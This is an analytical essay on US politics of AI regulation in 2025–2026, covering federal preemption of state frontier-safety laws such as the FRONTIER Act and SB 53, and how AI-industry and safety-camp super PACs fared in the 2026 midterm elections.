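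Defenders of state action answer that Congress seldom acts. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's frontier laws, has complained that apart from the TikTok ban, Congress has passed no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks. States can also try different approaches, and if one fails, the others can avoid it. The Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (2026) notes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Illinois has the first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier labs, and that California will soon certify outside evaluators.

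Trahan also argues that California's SB 53 has disproved the claim that state rules would give China the lead in AI, since many leading AI companies are still in the state. But the law has been in force for less than a year and requires little beyond disclosure, so it doesn't show what effect a demanding state law would have.

The cost argument is weak for frontier laws, because a lab can usually satisfy several disclosure laws by following the strictest. It is stronger for rules on the use of AI, which reach much smaller companies. The 2026 bills would mostly preempt frontier laws and leave the rules on use in place.

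### A ten-year ban and a 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans made the first attempt, which offered the states nothing in return. They put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, their budget package. Such packages need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules bar provisions unrelated to the budget from them, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money.

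Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. But she decided the exceptions didn't do enough to protect the ELVIS Act, which Nashville's musicians had won. She withdrew her support and moved to strike the ban, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

That count makes the senators look more united than they were. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed, though he still supported preemption.

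By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked for a way to add it to the annual defense bill. Governors and legislators of both parties objected, and the bill went ahead without the ban.

### The order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order with Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks at his side. He used it to create the Justice Department's litigation task force, threaten some broadband funds, and direct the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The order also called for draft legislation that would preempt state laws but spare those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

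Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticizes news outlets for reporting that the order had blocked state laws, which no executive order can do. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. The first argument is hard to make because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The second became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the pork sold there comes from other states.

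The order could still work by intimidation, because a small state may drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money. But six months later, states were regulating AI more, according to Associated Press reporter Levy (2026) in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Their new bills were narrower than earlier ones that would have held developers responsible for biased systems. Levy attributes the narrower approach to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too hard on the industry, so it's difficult to credit the order.

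The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Voters seem to side with EPIC. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. The question didn't measure whether people would trade state laws for a good federal one, which is the choice Congress faced next.

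### State power in exchange for federal duties

In June 2026 Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give critics of state AI laws a three-year ban on those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, in exchange for federal safety duties on frontier developers. States could still regulate how people use AI.

The duties in the House draft bill resemble those in state law. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, or pay up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing office, a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

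In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Steidler (2026) called the draft arguably the most important step Congress had ever taken on AI. Few organized groups were as positive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor. A House Democratic commission on AI also criticized the draft as inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

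Two groups that campaign for AI safety objected mainly to preemption. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to reject a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

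Steinhauser's test is a good one, but the draft did not clearly pass it, because the ban covered almost any law on how companies build models while the new duties covered only catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws would be "federalized" because state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call notes that the draft itself makes no distinction between federalizing those laws and preempting them.

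At METR's estimated pace, the length of task that AI can complete would also double ten times before a three-year ban expired. Still, an automatic end date would have given Congress a reason to return to the subject, and would have let the states regulate AI again if it didn't.

ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers expected the draft to fail in committee or on the House floor. The draft's sponsors soon scaled it back.

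### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, the same six House members, three from each party, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). It keeps the draft's rules for frontier developers but preempts a narrower set of state laws. It sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
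| Large | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Follow a published safety framework, register, and pay for an independent compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

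Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York, and 24 hours if it threatened imminent death or serious injury. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, unlike in California.

The bill's definition of an incident is a clear improvement on SB 53's because it includes loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and the company's lawyers could argue about the term. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the hack when she announced her support for the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

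An auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, which does little if the framework is weak. A verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe with any confidence, and a halt advocate would say that almost any risk could pass if the promised benefits were large enough.

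The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would usually get a chance to fix the problem before a first order, which could last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. A company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

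No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route. This would prevent some shutdowns like that of Anthropic's models in June, but officials could avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage. The bill also leaves the Secretary free to overrule the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who oversees the verifiers and is the Secretary's appointee.

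### Which state laws would go?

The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The table shows how far each bill would reach. Entries marked "probably" follow from the wording of the FRONTIER Act, which no court has interpreted.

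| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced for three years | Largely displaced, with no end date |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Part of California's SB 942, on marking AI content | Displaced for three years | Probably survives |
| Rules for employers and others who use AI | Survive | Survive |
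| Laws protecting minors from AI | Survive if they regulate use | Survive |

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the clause covers developers' disclosures, not employees' conduct. A kill-switch requirement like SB 1047's might also survive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general consumer and nuisance laws, which the bill expressly protects.

State attorneys general could sue under the federal law. But if the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration friendly to a company could sue it to delay a state that wanted tougher penalties.

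The bill leaves three gaps that its sponsors could easily fix. The first is that preemption has no separate start date, so it would begin when the president signed the bill. Companies would then have a year to publish their frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. States couldn't enforce their own versions of these requirements in the meantime.

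A well-funded lab with almost no revenue would also be exempt from the federal audit and, as under SB 53, from the requirement to have a safety framework. States couldn't impose either duty.

The last gap would grow over time as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring those models back under the rules.

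The bill's ban on "new" obligations could also cause years of litigation, because California could argue that the ban doesn't cover SB 53, which is already in force. The sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading, but judges generally start with the bill's text.

The preemption clause is almost useless to start-ups, because they would still face different state rules on hiring software and chatbots. They would benefit mainly from being exempt from the federal duties, and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin gave that exemption as a reason to sponsor the bill. Uniformity instead benefits the frontier labs, which are best able to afford compliance with three sets of rules.

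### What the legislators are after

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in a joint article that AI policy can last only "if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their theory is that Republicans could deliver votes in a Congress they controlled, while Democrats could make a law harder for the next majority to repeal. Obernolte, a former California legislator, wants clear national rules for developers. Democrats have large majorities in California's legislature, so he can limit what it does only through Congress.

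Trahan was in the minority and needed a Republican partner to get any duties. Other Democratic sponsors reasoned the same way. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the danger a "four-alarm fire" and the bill "not perfect", but argued that Congress needed one that could pass. Scott Peters of San Diego said that criticism of the June draft had produced a better bill.

Cruz, by contrast, worries that regulation will do more damage than AI. He often cites the 1990s, when the federal government mostly left the internet unregulated and American companies came to dominate it. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder them. Preemption fits the same theory, because a company with a federal waiver would still have to follow the laws of fifty states. The internet comparison has a weakness, because an AI system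 might break into another company's servers, which a failed website in 1998 couldn't do. Cruz's chairmanship has mattered as much as his arguments, because his committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation and a chair can decline to schedule a bill.

Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut think companies won't tell the truth about their models unless the law makes them. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also from September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules, which could include nationalization. The Energy Department is a sensible choice because its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets.

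Hawley, a populist Republican, and Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, worked together on AI licensing well before Trahan and Obernolte's bill. Neither represents a state that depends on the AI industry for many jobs. Hawley also opposed the 2025 ban on state laws, so he might vote for a strict federal law, but not for one that overrides state protections for children.

State legislators such as Wiener expect their laws to push Congress to act. When several big states have similar rules, companies become more willing to accept a federal law, and Congress has a tested text to copy. The FRONTIER Act supports this theory, since much of it comes almost directly from SB 53. It also shows the risk that Congress can copy a state's law and then forbid the state to improve it. Wiener doesn't oppose all preemption, since SB 53 itself stops California's cities and counties from writing their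 own rules on catastrophic risk for frontier developers. He represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so his voters include many people who build AI as well as people who fear it.

Committees have slowed all of this. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

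### After the Democratic victory

H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January, so sponsors will have to introduce any successor in the next one. Trahan is already preparing a tougher version that would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest labs and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk enough. Much of this resembles what Amodei proposed in November. Trahan writes that the original bill's safety rules once seemed the best she could hope for in a Republican Congress but are now "table stakes".

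Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to include mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim writes for Transformer, which has ties to the safety camp through its owner, the Tarbell Center, whose funders include Coefficient Giving.

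His argument rests partly on vote counts. The day after the election, Democrats looked likely to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members vote, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Unless that many Republicans break with Trump, Democrats need his agreement to pass a law.

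Hashim thinks Trump might, because he hates losing and may replace the advisers who told him to resist regulation. He also expects AI companies to oppose regulation less as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2029. Londono, at Cato, instead concludes from the same veto that only a light law can survive it. The FRONTIER Act's limit on presidential action could be another obstacle, because Trump's officials have enjoyed controlling models case by case and he may not want to give up that power.

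Democrats may not agree among themselves either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe a party divided among Sanders's allies, business-friendly members, supporters of safety audits and chip controls, and those who would start with easy measures such as disclosure. A party insider told them, "There is no plan." A member who prefers a ban on superintelligence may regard a disclosure law as a distraction, and one from a district that depends on data centers may want neither.

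Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Congress could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. That seems the most likely result if a bill passes, because Democrats have little reason to give up rules on children, hiring and consumer protection. Passing a bill by the spring looks optimistic, because the new majority has to organize its committees, choose among rival bills and find something that Trump wants. His White House has asked most often for preemption.

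But a stalemate hurts Democrats less than it did in 2025, when no frontier safety law was in force. If Trump vetoes a bill, California's law stays in force, New York's takes effect on January 1 and other states can keep adding their own. Companies that want a single national rulebook would still not have one, which gives them a reason to ask Trump to sign.

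## The 2026 elections as a test of political strategy

Three sets of donors spent heavily in the 2026 elections to influence AI policy, which the newly elected Congress takes up in 2027. All of them used super PACs, but they had different theories of how campaign spending changes policy.

### Three theories of campaign money

Leading the Future, the accelerationists' network, tries to deter lawmakers from regulating AI by defeating some of those who do. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from these donors and the firm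 Andreessen Horowitz at $125 million. The network supports Democrats through one branch, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

The AI industry's midterm spending follows the model of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Fairshake builds up a huge fund, punishes candidates who want stricter regulation, and gives money to friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. Deterrence is cheap if it works, because a lawmaker who has seen a colleague lose may drop a bill before the PAC spends any money against them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI donors wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

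The Public First network launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It tries to show lawmakers in both parties that supporting AI safety brings them help at election time. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic has given it $40 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, one of its leaders, said in April that it had more than $50 million in hand. It funds Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million.

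According to Sledge, Anthropic did not allow its money to go toward elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on its other work, freeing up other donors' money for campaigns.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together try to make the AI industry's support a liability for candidates who receive it. Gage reports that Guardrails draws on AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups openly attack candidates over AI and want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. Their strategy depends on voters caring who paid for a campaign, and voters often don't.

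### How much did they spend?

Published totals range from $72 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different things. The last two rows of the table come from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs, as of November 6 | Gage |
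| $79 million | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua, from White's tracker |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| More than $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits, as of September | Campaign Legal Center |

White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The combined figure is a poor measure of the AI industry's influence, since more than $64 million of it went to the crypto industry's attempt to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. People often combine the two industries' spending because Andreessen Horowitz and its executives fund both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and the two networks have spent on some of the same races, as Duong notes.

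The $180 million is larger than the AI spending totals because groups can save donations or spend them on something other than campaign advertisements. Some spending may also be hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

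Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from accelerationists and $44.4 million from safety reformers and populists, so the side that wanted stricter rules spent more on candidates. Donors from OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing sides on the main question of regulation, though Campaign Legal Center, which wants limits on money in politics, treats them as one industry buying favorable policy.

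### The primaries and Alex Bores

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. Few people vote in them, and in a district safe for one party, that party's primary usually decides who goes to Congress.

The money had mixed results from the start. In March, Leading the Future's candidate Laurie Buckhout won a Republican House primary in North Carolina. La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills regulating AI and crypto, won a Democratic House primary in Illinois the same month, as Fortune (2026) reports. Crypto groups had spent $2.5 million against him.

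The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future wanted to defeat candidates like Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, and spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores came second.

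Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks in this race, or 42% of their spending on primaries. White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*, lists $19.2 million spent supporting Bores and $8.2 million opposing him. The tracker probably includes groups outside the two networks.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the lesson for other lawmakers is unclear. He had roughly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. A state legislator could reasonably conclude that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition and even better-funded support. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ..."

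### The results in November

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a close race backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. By Sataua's count, American Mission and a super PAC that supports data centers spent $4.8 million to help her over the cycle. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

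Public First helped Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, win a House seat in heavily Democratic San Francisco. The table shows the results for the other candidates Gage names.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

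In Florida's 25th District, the two networks supported opposing candidates. Public First spent about $857,000 supporting Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent supporting Moskowitz, but Singer lost.

Bores lost, but Congress will include Wiener, Rutinel and Ford, who all supported AI regulation as state legislators. Rutinel sponsored what *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. These election results are a poor outcome for a strategy of making regulators afraid for their careers.

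All five general-election candidates that Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, as did all six that Tomorrow Together opposed. The well-known "11 for 11" record covers ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown defeated in Ohio.

### How many close races did Leading the Future enter?

Hashim writes that South Carolina was the only competitive race Leading the Future played in. Gage counts three and says the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. The counts differ because of what "entered" means. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the network's $509,000 for Buckhout went to her primary campaign, so counting her race makes sense only if a group is responsible for every candidate it has ever helped. By that standard, the list should also include Moskowitz, who won a race that Sataua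 includes among the most competitive.

At least four candidates backed by Leading the Future faced close races, and three of them lost, but only Graham's campaign received a large sum.

Sources also disagree about the Alliance for a Better Future. Gage calls it a pro-AI group and an ally of Leading the Future, while The American Conservative quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, on the harm AI does to children and workers. Both descriptions have some support. In Kansas, the group paid for an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", according to White. A social conservative can like the technology, want limits on chatbots for children, and not trust progressives to write the rules. The group supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, who all lost. It spent only about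 $2 million on them, so classifying it as pro-AI or socially conservative hardly changes the spending totals. But because the group may not be accelerationist, their defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected accelerationism.

### Safe seats and advertisements that avoid AI

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was favored and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a safe incumbent may still earn the group gratitude and a meeting, but the win doesn't show that its money changed votes.

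AI groups took the same cautious approach in the fall. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. AI money could therefore have changed who won in very few races.

The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret, because a voter who chose a candidate based on an ad that never mentioned AI wasn't expressing an opinion about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned it. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah that praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and one in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

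This is only a limited problem for deterrence, because Leading the Future needs lawmakers to notice who paid for an ad and can use whatever message works on voters. But it means neither network can claim a victory as a mandate for its policies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together took a bigger risk by attacking candidates over AI itself, so their results would be better evidence of public opinion if so many other things hadn't happened that year.

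### A wave that defeated Republicans anyway

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In a year like that, a group that opposes Republicans will seem to have a better strategy than one that supports them, no matter how much either spends.

The results in the table fit this explanation closely. Party alone would have predicted 11 of the 12 outcomes, all except Ricketts's, and the network supporting each candidate would have been a much weaker predictor. Nine of the ten candidates Guardrails and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is too little evidence for a theory.

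Other rich donors also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate in Texas lost, as did the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson in their own races. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. The AI results fit Leicht's prediction that crypto's method would work less well for AI. But crypto's own losses suggest that the method works poorly in a wave year even for an industry that few voters think about.

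A better test would compare candidates whom AI groups supported or opposed with candidates in similar districts or states where those groups took no side. For example, if Graham fell further behind the usual Republican vote than other Republicans in similar states, that would suggest her industry support hurt her.

### Did AI decide votes?

NBC's exit poll found that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor for 56% of voters. Trahan cites this and the local votes against data centers to conclude that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, likewise sees a united public rejecting AI and the tech oligarchs. Merchant cites a Semafor count of Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races who ran ads against technology companies or data centers. Hashim disagrees, writing that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside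 certain local races and ballot measures. This is a concession from a publication with ties to the safety camp, which would gain from the opposite conclusion.

The poll and Hashim's judgment are compatible. A voter can call several issues major factors, and most who did would probably have chosen the same party if nobody had mentioned AI. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the result includes people who worry about electricity bills but have no opinion on frontier models. It also doesn't show which way the issue pushed respondents.

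However, an issue can decide a close race by changing only a few votes. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 percentage points, so Graham would have tied if about one voter in 45 had switched from Andrews to her. If "Data Center Darline" persuaded that many people, it decided the race, but no published figure shows whether it did. The safest conclusion is that AI became an issue candidates had to talk about and may have tipped a few races. Hendrix (2026) makes a similar point in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* about candidates having to take positions on AI and data centers.

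### What each group plans for 2028

Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is committed to several election cycles. Its spokesperson said "2028 will show who actually cares." Sam Altman had been less confident in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Deterrence depends on reputation, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November. But the strategy could still be deterring legislators from writing bills, which election results wouldn't show.

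Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." Its Democrats can now argue that supporting AI safety does a candidate no harm. The network has much less to offer Republicans, because most of those it backed lost. That weakens the part of its theory that matters most for a lasting law, which would need support from both parties. Republicans might find that argument about AI safety more convincing in 2028 if the national mood is less hostile to them, particularly in primaries, where Public First helped Ricketts.

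Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic." The best evidence that this is happening is the donors' behavior. After New York, Leading the Future stayed out of most close races even though it had $34 million available in late October, and observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The network may also simply have preferred to back likely winners, as Fairshake often does.

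Guardrails' success could also hurt Public First. Voters who learn to distrust AI money may not distinguish between a venture capitalist who opposes regulation and a lab that asks for it. In 2028, a candidate who wants strict AI laws might have to refuse help from Anthropic's allies.
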